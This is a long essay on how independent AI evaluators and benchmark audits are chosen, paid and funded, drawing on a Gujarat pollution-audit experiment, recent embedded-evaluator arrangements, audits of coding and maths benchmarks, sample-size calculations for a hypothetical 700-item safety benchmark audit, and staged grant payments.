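In the first year of the experiment, Gujarat had 42 audit firms and hundreds of plants. By contrast, only a handful of companies develop frontier AI models, so an evaluator that loses one as a client loses a large part of its market. The evaluators are also small. Brundage and colleagues put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. But evaluators' reputations are easier to follow in a small field, and Duflo and colleagues think this can encourage accuracy. They add that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States did not stay reliable without regulatory oversight.

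Measurement is a bigger problem. The auditors and back-checkers in Gujarat measured the same chemicals at the same outlets with the same technology, and the law set a limit for each chemical. Evaluators of AI disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability, and Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators often don't state the criteria for passing or failing a test. Small differences in the setup, the model version or even the timing of a test can change the result, so two honest evaluators may get different answers. Bonuses for matching a second evaluator could then reward people for guessing what the other will do instead of looking for problems everybody has missed.

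The bias would probably also take a different form in AI evaluation. Gujarat's auditors invented readings, but an AI evaluator who wants to keep a client can report truthfully after agreeing to a short test or a narrow question. A back-checker who repeated the same short test would confirm the result, so a useful back-check has to examine whether the evaluator tried hard enough.

Finally, Gujarat's regulator could close a plant. More accurate audits made the dirtiest plants cut their pollution because a penalty was likely to follow. Most AI evaluations have no comparable consequence, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations conducted inside AI companies may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

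Benchmark audits are the closest match. In the hypothetical audit of 700 items, a funder could wait until the team had delivered its judgements, then pick 140 items at random and pay other reviewers to judge those items again. The reviewers might still disagree about doubtful items, but they would quickly expose a team that had not read the items.

### Other ways to choose and pay the auditor

Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model, because there is so little evidence about any of them. But each proposal can still be judged by whether it removes the auditor's hope of repeat business and whether a field with so few evaluators could use it.

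#### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Each leading AI company might pay in 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. They estimated this at about $10 million to $50 million, given capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. That range is right for a single company, but the fund as a whole would be larger. Four companies that each spent $50 billion would contribute $100 million a year between them. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues give the UK AI Security Institute's annual funding as £66 million.

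Capital spending is an awkward base for the contribution. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company may have little capital spending, and a cloud company would have to decide how much of each data centre counts as general-purpose AI. A levy on spending on all computing, bought or rented, would be harder to avoid.

The proposal addresses the main problem, because the company under assessment would neither choose the assessor nor negotiate the fee. But the funding might not last, because contributions would be voluntary. A company that disliked a report could stop paying, although a commitment of several years would make that harder. Koivula and Tlaie also wanted an independent nonprofit to run the fund, as the Meridian Institute then ran the AI Safety Fund. Because the institute has since closed, a new fund's charter should say who takes over if the administrator closes.

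#### Companies pay but do not select

MINT reports that Brundage has suggested a simpler rule, under which "auditees can pay but not select". The company would pay for its audit, but someone else would choose the auditor. This needs no new fund or tax, so a legislature could add it to an existing audit requirement.

The rule works only if the company has no say over the price either. A company that can negotiate the fee can use it to reward a limited audit or punish an ambitious one. The company should pay a fixed sum into an account before the auditor is chosen. The Gujarat experiment did not test this arrangement, because the money in its pool was raised for the study, not paid in by the plants. Still, an auditor whose fee and future assignments don't depend on the plant has little reason to care where the money came from, so who selects the auditor is probably more important than who pays.

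#### Random or official assignment

Selecting auditors by random draw is hard to manipulate, and it worked in Gujarat, where any certified auditor could measure any plant. But AI evaluators specialise. Apollo Research studies deception by models and SecureBio studies biological risks, so a draw from all evaluators could assign SecureBio to test for deception, which is outside its specialty. A draw within each specialty would often include only two or three evaluators, and fewer after excluding those with conflicts of interest.

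A regulator could instead match evaluators to companies by expertise. This would make better use of scarce evaluators, but it would give the regulator discretion that companies would lobby to influence. Evaluators would need a long time to learn how a company trains and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than one year when auditing a new company requires this kind of initial work. An evaluator with a guaranteed three-year term could write a harsh report in the first year without losing the other two.

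Random selection may be more useful for deciding which claims to check than for assigning evaluators to companies. Even if a company keeps the same evaluator for years, an outside body can randomly choose which of its claims a second evaluator will examine.

#### Caps on income from one client

Capping the share of an evaluator's income that comes from developers limits how much it can lose if one leaves. FAR.AI's 10% limit covers fees from all developers combined, but a cap could also apply to each client separately. If an evaluator had four developers as clients and none could supply more than 10% of its income, at least 60% would have to come from elsewhere. A large consultancy could meet that condition easily, but a small specialist would need philanthropists or governments to pay for most of its work.

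Capping an auditor's workload also doesn't remove the incentive to build a reputation for leniency. Gujarat limited each audit team to 15 plants, but being lenient with one plant could still help an auditor win work from another. Developers may react to a harsh report in more similar ways than their evaluators would like.

#### Rotation

Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to rotate after a set period, as auditors of companies listed in the United Kingdom must. Rotation limits friendships between assessors and the companies they assess, and gives a successor the chance to find what the previous assessor missed. Three former chairmen of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation of financial auditors in testimony on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Congress did not adopt the requirement.

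Gujarat is evidence against relying on rotation. Its failed system already had a three-year limit, but the plants also chose the next auditor. Rotation has serious drawbacks in AI as well, because a company could run out of qualified evaluators after a few changes, and each departing team would take its knowledge of the company with it. Rotation makes sense as a supplement to outside selection once there are more evaluators.

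#### Payment by governments or insurers

If a government funds evaluations from general taxes, the evaluator no longer needs a fee from the developer. The evaluator still depends on the developer for access unless the law requires developers to cooperate. A government that wants its AI companies to grow quickly may also prefer not to hear bad news about them, and the next government may cut the budget.

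Brundage and colleagues see insurers as natural clients for auditors, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. This gives insurers a good reason to want accurate information about ordinary losses. But Koivula and Tlaie point out that the risks from advanced AI could affect the whole world at once, which makes them difficult to insure. An insurer also has little reason to pay for information about a disaster so large that it couldn't cover the claims.

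### Cost, expertise, antitrust and slow procurement

Outside selection and back-checks cost more than letting companies buy the cheapest audit. The researchers estimated that the Gujarat reform had a gross cost of about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control, and benefits of $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, and nobody can yet make a similar estimate for AI. But the proposed levy would take 50 cents from every $1,000 of capital spending, so expense is not a convincing objection for the largest developers. It is a stronger objection for small ones, which a law could exempt.

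A better objection is that administrators may not know enough to choose evaluators well. A company knows where its own models are hard to test, while an official may pick the evaluator with the best marketing. Koivula and Tlaie would have the fund set minimum requirements, such as a record of testing models and good internal security, with advice from industry, academics and nonprofits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators could form consortia or subcontract when none has all the expertise needed. These measures would help allocate existing experts but wouldn't increase their number. Guaranteed demand for several years would do more to attract recruits.

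Antitrust law could be an obstacle to a pooled fund, since competitors contributing to it could jointly hold down an evaluator's price or exclude one they disliked. Koivula and Tlaie reply that an independent nonprofit should run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. This answer is more convincing if companies can only comment, because voting on which evaluators qualify would give them collectively the power over evaluators that each company had alone.

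Public procurement is slow, and Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks for an assessment and often get only days. A separate tender for each model would therefore still be open when the model came out. A government or fund can avoid this by approving a panel of evaluators and agreeing prices in advance. In Gujarat, the organisers similarly asked all certified auditors at the start of each year whether they wanted to take part, then allocated plants according to how many teams each firm had.

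### Who chooses and who pays in 2026

New laws and promises have created demand for evaluations, but they mostly let the company choose its evaluator. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028. A developer that commissions its own audit is in much the same position as a Gujarat plant before the reform. Illinois legislators could add random back-checks before the requirement takes effect, without changing who pays.

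The European Union's code of practice also relies on companies to find their evaluators. According to Brundage and colleagues, it requires outside evaluation only to the extent that a signatory can find qualified assessors. A shortage of evaluators therefore weakens the rule, and companies have little incentive to search widely. Signing the code is voluntary, though signatories are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

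The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the accord's call for companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" and reports that how to fund such evaluators remained an open question.

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further by committing the company to give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Amodei compared the idea to regulators sometimes placing supervisors inside a bank. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also points to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies,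 which no payment rule would remove. He is right that a voluntary arrangement differs from supervision. But he goes too far in concluding that METR cannot be a meaningful check, since a published finding can embarrass a company even if the company is free to ignore it.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, working through its AI business Faculty. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would pay for the work, though Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. The fee may be minor for a company of Accenture's size, but Accenture's other business with Anthropic is more worrying. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. It also notes that a group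 of evaluators published an open letter opposing embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work inside the company. It stated that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement better than a paid contractor does, but any embedded evaluator depends on the company it evaluates for access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material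 or model architecture. It also reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers the four evaluators good choices but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI gives each evaluator what it considers necessary for a particular assessment. Apollo, for example, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months.

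Evaluators' access depends partly on employees' willingness to talk. OpenAI fired three employees in October over their handling of sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed their account. Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues who believe the two may tell evaluators less.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but rules about audit fees would not have covered the offer.

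## Scoping and pricing a benchmark audit

The price of a benchmark audit depends mainly on how many items people read, how long each item takes and how many people read the same item. These all depend on the question the audit is meant to answer. Checking whether an answer key is right takes experts many hours, while checking whether models have memorised it takes mostly computer time. A team should therefore settle on its question before it names a price.

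### What an audit can check

Checking an answer key often means working out the answers again, so the cost depends on the subject. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, checking a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. Anyone can find some other errors by comparing two files. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* describes a ScienceAgentBench task whose instruction named one file of heart recordings while the reference solution read another, a mismatch that several rounds of human review had missed.

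A grader, meaning the program, person or model that scores the answers, can be too strict or too lax. Reviewers check for both problems by looking for right answers among those the grader failed and wrong answers among those it passed. They need real answers to do this, so the audit budget has to cover model runs. Wang and colleagues audited several benchmarks with and without records of models' attempts. On average, the audits that used only the task files caught 53% of the major issues that the auditor found with those records.

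Graders in safety benchmarks deserve particular attention. Wang and colleagues traced 51% of the issues in safety and alignment benchmarks to the evaluation, more than to the instructions or the computing environment. Many of these benchmarks use a language model as the grader. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare such a grader's scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

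Contamination means that a model's training data included the test items or their answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a largely automated check. For each of the benchmark's 500 programming problems, GPT-5 had 15 turns to get three other models to reveal details they had memorized. A judge model rated what they revealed, another checked that GPT-5's prompts had not disclosed too much, and people read the strongest examples. All three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem text for some tasks.

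That check needs little human labour, but it shows only that a model remembers an item, not how much the memory raised its score. Measuring that effect requires writing new items of the same difficulty and comparing results, which is closer to building a benchmark than to auditing one.

An audit can also check whether the items measure what the benchmark's maker says they measure. If a safety benchmark had 700 faultless items but they were all crude requests that every current model refuses, a high score would reveal little about harder cases. People who know the subject need a few days to judge this, and the work costs about the same for 70 items as for 700. The result is an argument about the whole benchmark, so it doesn't belong in an error rate.

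Repairing the faults is a separate job with its own price. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) sets out an audit workflow for Terminal-Bench in which AI agents propose fixes and maintainers review them, because repairs often involve human judgement. It also warns that tasks relying on live online services can change in difficulty after the audit. An audit report should therefore state which version the team examined and when.

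### What three audits in 2026 found

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from an older set of problems. Each problem gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project, and hidden tests check whether the model's fix works. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 the best scores were rising more slowly, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were the cause.

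OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked every issue they raised. The reviewers found material faults in 82 problems, or 59.4%. In 49 of them, the tests required a detail that the description didn't mention, such as a particular function name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

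OpenAI was checking its own selection of problems, and its own models' scores were at stake. But the contamination result was unflattering to OpenAI too, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

Five months later, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI then examined those in two ways. In the first, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). In the second, five engineers separately reviewed each task, which gave 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken.

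Here OpenAI was auditing other people's work, although its own models' scores were again at stake. Others had reached a similar view. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* includes an account from someone who audited the whole set alone and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range is lower than OpenAI's figure partly because it excludes tasks that are too easy to pass. The auditor reported the problem to the benchmark's public repository and got no reply.

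Epoch AI audited FrontierMath, the benchmark it makes with funding from OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. The corrected version came out in June and addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed. Most of the problems are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the count, but a benchmark maker has little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes.

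### Why failed items contain more faults

The 59.4% figure is the error rate among the SWE-bench Verified problems OpenAI examined, all of which a strong model kept failing, but it is easy to misquote as the rate for the whole benchmark. A model will keep failing a problem whose tests reject correct answers, so a sample of repeated failures includes faulty problems as well as hard ones.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect in image recognition, where people have relabelled all 50,000 images of a standard test set. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of all the images, 28% of those that one particular classifier got wrong, and 61% of the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers got wrong.

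Guo relates these quantities by

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, $f$ is the share of images that every classifier gets wrong, $c$ is the share of all the wrongly labelled images that fall in that group, and $\theta$ is the share of wrong labels within the group. If wrongly labelled images fail more often than the rest, $c$ is larger than $f$, and so $\theta$ is larger than $\pi$. With $\pi$ at 11.1%, $f$ at 3.8% and $\theta$ at 61%, $c$ comes to about 21%. The hardest images were full of errors, yet about four-fifths of all the errors were somewhere else.

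The percentages for photographs won't carry over to code or safety items, but the mechanism should, because a faulty answer key marks a good model's correct answers wrong in any subject. Careful selection can weaken this effect. For the hard image set ImageNet-A, people chose clear photographs from those a classifier had got wrong, and one annotator's blind labels put the set's error rate at 10%, no higher than the rate for ordinary images.

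For SWE-bench Verified, the 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the 500. That is a minimum if the reviewers were right about those 82, because it is based on the assumption that the 362 problems outside the audit are all sound. The 30% for SWE-Bench Pro is similarly based on the assumption that every task the filter passed is sound. The 42% for FrontierMath needs no such assumption because Epoch reviewed the whole benchmark, though Epoch may have missed some errors.

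Lax graders are the main fault an audit of failed items will miss. If a test accepts an incomplete fix, models pass it and the problem never looks hard. OpenAI's filter for SWE-Bench Pro also covered the tests and the models' attempts, and the engineers judged that tests checking too little were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. In a safety benchmark, a lax grader passes unsafe responses and makes models look safer than they are, so an audit limited to failures could miss the most dangerous faults.

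A random sample avoids these problems. *SALUS* (2026) reports a manual review of 200 tasks drawn at random from the 1,534 in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. The reviewers found errors in 68 of the 200 (34.0%), so the rate for all 1,534 tasks is probably between about 28% and 40%. The BIRD team later published an update after its own manual review, but the update left 47 of the 68 faulty tasks unchanged.

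### How many of the 700 items to check

The team with the 700-item safety benchmark wants to know what share of the items would fail a safe response or pass an unsafe one. Contamination is outside that question, and so is whether the benchmark predicts how models behave in real use. (The prices and hours that follow are invented too.)

The usual formula for the size of a random sample is

$$n_0 = \frac{Z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

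where $e$ is the margin of error, $p$ is the expected share of faulty items and $Z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A team that doesn't know $p$ should use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. With a margin of 5 percentage points, $n_0$ is about 384. *IncompeBench* (2026), a benchmark for music search, used the same formula to decide that people should check 385 of its machine-made labels.

The formula assumes an endless supply of items, but this benchmark has only 700, and each item the team checks leaves one fewer to guess about. The finite-population correction allows for that:

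$$n = \frac{n_0}{1 + (n_0 - 1)/N}$$

With $N$ at 700, $n$ is about 248. Widening the margin to 10 points reduces $n_0$ to about 96 and $n$ to about 85, which is roughly a third of the work.

The margin covers only sampling error. It doesn't cover error from reviewers who miss faults or apply different standards, which can be larger. The two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro examined the same 286 tasks, but the shares of the full benchmark they found faulty differed by 6.7 percentage points. Extra money may be better spent on defining a fault clearly, with worked examples, than on narrowing the margin.

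### A budget for the audit

Two reviewers who each spend 1.5 hours per item on 248 items will work a total of 744 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that costs $74,400. The other budget lines are smaller.

| | 5-point margin (248 items) | 10-point margin (85 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent reviews of each item | $74,400 | $25,500 |
| Third reviewer for disagreements | $7,500 | $2,550 |
| Training and practice items | $4,000 | $4,000 |
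| Model runs and automated screening | $2,100 | $2,100 |
| Maker's right of reply | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Analysis, writing and publication | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Reserve of about 15% | $16,000 | $7,700 |
| Total | $120,000 | $57,850 |

Most of the total depends on the estimate of 1.5 hours per review, so that is the assumption to check first. At half an hour per review, the main line would fall to $24,800, and at three hours it would rise to $148,800. The reserve would cover about 19 extra minutes per review if nothing else drew on it. The team can test the estimate by timing itself on half a dozen items before it applies.

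Two reviewers is a modest number. OpenAI used five in its July audit and at least six in February. Hiring five here would raise the budget's main line to $186,000. A single reviewer would save $37,200, but nobody could then tell a clear fault from one person's opinion. The budget assumes that the two reviewers disagree on one item in five and that a third person spends 1.5 hours on each disputed item.

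The training budget covers a written guide and ten practice items. Before its engineers began reviewing, OpenAI trained them on the benchmark's goals, the types of fault and borderline cases. It also had them form a view of each task before they looked at the automated analysis. The hypothetical team should do the same, because reviewers who have read a plausible claim that a task is faulty will tend to find the fault.

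The model runs produce real responses, so reviewers can see how the scoring rules handle them. The same budget line covers screening all 700 items with a language model. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* puts the cost of auditing 50 complex biology tasks with five models at under $15. At that rate, 700 items would cost about $210.

One reason to spend $74,400 on human labour when a machine could read everything for $210 is that the machine makes mistakes. People who checked 56 of the major issues reported by Wang and colleagues' tool fully confirmed 73% and found 91% at least partly correct. The tool also misses faults. It exactly matched 62.5% of the issues that experts had found in a set of biology tasks. An error rate based only on the tool's reports could be too high or too low, and without human reviews the team would not know which.

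The team can still run the screen on the 452 items outside the sample and publish what it flags as possible faults, separate from the error rate. The team can also compare the screen's flags with the reviewers' judgements on the 248 sampled items to learn how often the screen is wrong, and use that to improve its estimate for the whole benchmark. *SALUS* proposes a similar combination.

The budget line for the right of reply pays the team to answer the benchmark maker's objections and reread disputed items. The maker may know why an odd-looking rule is correct, and errors it points out before publication cost much less than those it points out afterwards. The last budget line for work covers the analysis, the report and a public file of every judgement, so that other people can fix the items or disagree.

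A funder that wants the kind of back-check used in Gujarat should pay for it separately. Having one outside reviewer repeat the audit on a random 50 of the 248 items would cost $7,500 at the same rates. If a university hosts the team, it will add its overhead charge to the total.

Accepting the wider margin would save $62,150, slightly more than half the budget. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how people will use the result. If a quarter of the sampled items were faulty, the smaller audit would put the true share between about 16% and 34%, and the larger one between about 21% and 29%. Either result would be a good reason to stop quoting the benchmark's scores until somebody repaired it.

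The larger audit is worth the extra money if faults are likely to be rare, because a 5% estimate from the smaller sample could mean a true rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly 10%. It would also give the benchmark's maker about three times as many confirmed faults to fix. If no outsider has examined the benchmark, the smaller audit is probably the better first purchase, especially when the team has no record of such work.

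### What funders ask for

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) issued a *Request for Proposals* for work on capability evaluations in three areas: benchmarks for capabilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe, the science of evaluation, and better access and tools for outside evaluators. By mid-April it had stopped taking applications and directed suitable proposals to its general call on AI governance and policy. Calls like this open and close within months, so a team should check each funder's current page before writing anything.

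A benchmark audit would have fitted the second area. Open Philanthropy wanted research on how evaluation results can mislead, including ways to account for contamination, new versions of leading benchmarks and more rigorous measurement of how models perform on them. It didn't explicitly ask for counts of faulty items. It would consider work on ordinary capabilities if the methods could transfer to dangerous ones, so an applicant auditing a benchmark of ordinary capabilities would have had to explain how the methods could transfer.

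The criteria for new benchmarks also suggest what this funder would want to learn from an audit. The funder wanted tasks that measure what they claim to measure, stay hard enough to be useful as models improve, and give clear evidence of serious risk when a model does well. It also asked for private test sets and a full description of the experimental setup. A team could therefore strengthen its case by choosing a benchmark that developers or governments already use in decisions about dangerous capabilities. The funder supported two such candidates, LAB-Bench and Cybench, through an earlier call, so an auditor of either should seek money elsewhere or disclose the connection prominently.

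Open Philanthropy suggested that applicants spend at most an hour on an expression of interest, and aimed to answer within three weeks. Applicants who passed this stage then spent an estimated two to six hours on a full proposal and waited up to another three weeks. Because a grant investigator worked with them on a final budget only after that, the expression of interest needs a credible price but not a detailed one.

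A short proposal should state the question, who would act on the answer, the method, the price and anything that might bias the team. It helps to offer a cheaper version, because the funder can then see what the extra money buys. For the invented audit, this would be enough:

> Developers quote scores on (benchmark) in their system cards, but no outsider has checked its 700 items. We want to estimate what share of them would fail a safe response or pass an unsafe one. Two reviewers will independently judge a random 248 items, and a third will settle disagreements. Our estimate will be within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, not counting reviewer mistakes. We will show the maker our draft findings, then publish the report and every judgement, whether we find many faults or none. The audit will take six months and cost $120,000. A version with 85 items would cost $57,850 and have a margin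 of 10 points. When we timed ourselves on six items, a review took about 1.5 hours. (Names), who have previously (relevant work), will do the reviews. We take no money from AI developers or from the benchmark's maker.

If the funder is interested, the team should also be ready to supply its written definition of a fault, a line-by-line budget, and a few of the items it timed, with both reviewers' notes. The notes are probably the most persuasive, because the funder can use them to check whether two people using the same definition reach the same judgement.

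## Dividing a grant into tranches and writing the conditions

A funder may hesitate to send $120,000 all at once to a team that has never done an audit. It can instead commit the full sum and pay it in tranches, each released on a stated date or when the team meets a stated condition, called a milestone, such as finishing a protocol or delivering a dataset. The wording of the milestones matters more than their number, because a carelessly worded milestone can give the team a financial reason to find faults or to overlook them.

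### Why funders pay in parts

A funder can learn from a small first payment before it commits more. The invented team based its budget on six timed items. After 40 items, the funder will have a much better idea of how long a review takes and how often two reviewers agree. If reviews take twice as long as planned, it is better to find out while most of the money is unspent.

Paying in parts also limits the loss if the team can't do the work. If the chance of that were one in five, a funder who paid everything at the start would lose $24,000 on average, while one who first paid $21,000 for a pilot, and stopped there if the team couldn't do the work, would lose $4,200 on average.

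Holding back part of a grant also gives the funder leverage. A team waiting for a payment has a reason to finish the dull parts of the job, such as cleaning up the file of judgements. But a funder could use the same leverage to get a conclusion changed, so an audit agreement should make payment depend only on delivery.

Venture capitalists invest in young companies in stages for similar reasons. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Investors monitored companies more often in industries with fewer tangible assets, more research and development spending, and higher market values relative to book values, which usually means buyers are paying for future growth. Outsiders find it hard to judge how such companies are doing. Tian (2011), in *The Causes and Consequences of Venture Capital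 Stage Financing*, found that investors farther from a company used more rounds of financing, with less time between them and less money in each. This suggests that investors use staging partly as a substitute for watching the work.

A funder can monitor a benchmark audit more easily than a start-up. The team could keep a shared log of which items each reviewer has finished and how long each item took, leaving out the verdicts. A funder who can see this log needs fewer tranches, and one who already knows the team's work may not need to divide the grant at all.

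A more important difference from venture capital is that an auditor who finds no faults may have done the job perfectly, whereas a start-up that misses its sales target has given its investors bad news. Funders can therefore start with a small payment, as venture capitalists do, but they shouldn't give more money to whoever produces the most exciting results.

### What staging costs the team

After a 40-item pilot, each of the two main reviewers would still have 312 hours of work left. Few qualified people will keep that much time free for work that may not be funded. The team can ask them to wait without pay or look for reviewers after the funder decides, which delays the audit and may mean settling for whoever is available.

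Reports also take time. If each one takes 20 hours at $100 an hour, three reports cost $6,000, or 5% of the grant. The same money would pay for two reviews of each of 20 items.

Gaps between payments can damage the data. A reviewer who has no work for a month may take another job, and the replacement will need training and may be stricter or more lenient. If the share of items marked faulty then rises, the audit team will have trouble telling whether the items got worse or the new reviewer is stricter.

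Larger funders know about this problem. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) makes phased awards, which are two-part grants where the second part depends on the first. In an early version, the *Phased Innovation Award*, the National Cancer Institute promised "minimal or no funding gap" between a feasibility study and the development that followed.

### How NIH runs phased awards

Applicants for a phased award describe both phases at the start. NIH's current programme on the biology of addiction, *Exploratory Clinical Neuroscience Research on Substance Use Disorders (R61/R33 Clinical Trial Optional)*, allows up to two years and $500,000 in direct costs for the first phase, and up to three years with no fixed budget limit for the second. Applicants must propose well-defined, quantifiable milestones that do more than restate the project's aims. NIH withdraws any application without milestones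 before reviewers see it.

The milestones for moving to the second phase are separate from the yearly ones. NCATS, NIH's centre for translational science, calls them "go/no go" criteria and has a panel review them with the rest of the application. NIAID, the institute for allergy and infectious diseases, had its staff negotiate the milestones before it made the first award. The researcher therefore knows the criteria before starting the work. A funder that writes them after seeing the pilot can make them fit whatever decision it prefers.

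The researcher's application for the second phase is usually due 60 days before the first phase ends, according to *Phased and Transition Awards*, a guide from the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS). The application includes a progress report, a plan for the second phase and updated paperwork, and NINDS warns that preparing it can take a significant amount of time. Institute staff review it without sending it to outside reviewers. An audit with a six-week pilot would need a much lighter procedure, because a deadline 60 days before the pilot ended would fall before the grant began.

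A grantee can meet every milestone and still not receive the next tranche. One National Cancer Institute programme offers funding for two years of preparation and then up to four years for a trial of a health intervention in ordinary care. Whether NIH funds the trial depends on the milestones, feasibility, available funds and the institute's priorities.

A public agency that depends on yearly budgets may have no alternative to this wording, but it would seriously weaken an audit grant. A foundation that disliked the pilot's result could say its priorities had changed, and the team could not prove otherwise. A private funder can usually avoid this by setting aside the full sum when it signs.

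### What can release a payment

A tranche can be tied to a **date** alone. For example, the funder pays $50,000 on 1 March, whatever has happened by then. The funder has nothing to check, and the evaluation's findings can't affect the payment. But the funder must pay even if the team has done no work, so this condition is best for evaluators with a good record.

A funder can tie a payment to completed work by naming something specific the team must deliver, such as a file with two judgements and written reasons for each of 104 items. Anybody can check this by opening the file. "Substantial progress" is a much worse condition because the funder can decide later what it means. Even a precise condition can reward haste, since a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each item will meet it sooner than one who spends the full 1.5 hours.

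A tranche can depend on the quality of the work, with an outside expert reading a sample of the judgements and deciding whether they are good enough. This would catch reviews rushed through in ten minutes. But a funder who hoped for a different result, whether more or less critical of the benchmark, may call the work superficial or careless. The parties can reduce this risk by naming the expert in the agreement and asking the expert only whether each judgement follows the written definition of a fault.

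**The finding.** The funder pays if the team finds a certain number of faults, or fewer than a certain number.

Most audits need a mixture of dates, completed work and a quality check. A condition based on the finding requires much more caution.

### Paying for a particular finding

Some funders have good reasons to make payments depend on what the research finds. In its addiction programme, NIH strongly encourages applicants to make their milestones clinically meaningful, for example by considering the size of the effect or establishing that it is robust. A project might measure whether a pattern of brain activity predicts relapse, then spend the second phase building on that result. The researchers still have an incentive to make the effect look large, but NIH would waste a lot of money if it funded the second phase when the pattern predicted almost nothing.

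The second phase of an audit answers the pilot's question more precisely, and the answer is useful whether the benchmark is sound or broken. The funder therefore doesn't need a particular pilot result to justify the second phase.

A condition based on the result also gives the team a financial incentive to classify doubtful items one way. Suppose the funder will continue only if the pilot finds at least six faults in 40 items. The reviewers find five clear faults and three items that they could reasonably classify either way. Calling one of the three a fault would secure the remaining $99,000 of the grant. If the benchmark's maker were paying and would continue only if the pilot found five faults or fewer, the team would have the same incentive to call all three sound.

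Tying payment to a result can affect the result even if nobody lies. Reviewers who need the money only have to recheck the doubtful items with that in mind. A threshold for releasing money would give them a number to aim for, as the legal limit did for Gujarat's pollution auditors.

Perfectly honest reviewers wouldn't solve the problem. A funder who continued only after alarming pilots would pay for full audits only of benchmarks that already looked bad. Readers of those audits would get an exaggerated idea of how bad benchmarks are in general. (Stopping early can also distort the estimate for a single benchmark, which the study's design has to take into account.)

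The one good argument for looking at the finding anyway is that the pilot may already settle the decision. Suppose it finds that 20 of 40 items are faulty. The true share for the whole benchmark is then probably between about 35% and 65%. Developers should stop quoting scores on the benchmark if the share is anywhere in that range, so spending another $99,000 to narrow it would change nobody's decision. The same money could pay for repairs or for an audit of a benchmark whose quality is still unknown. A rule requiring the funder to continue would waste money, and the funder's donors would be right to complain.

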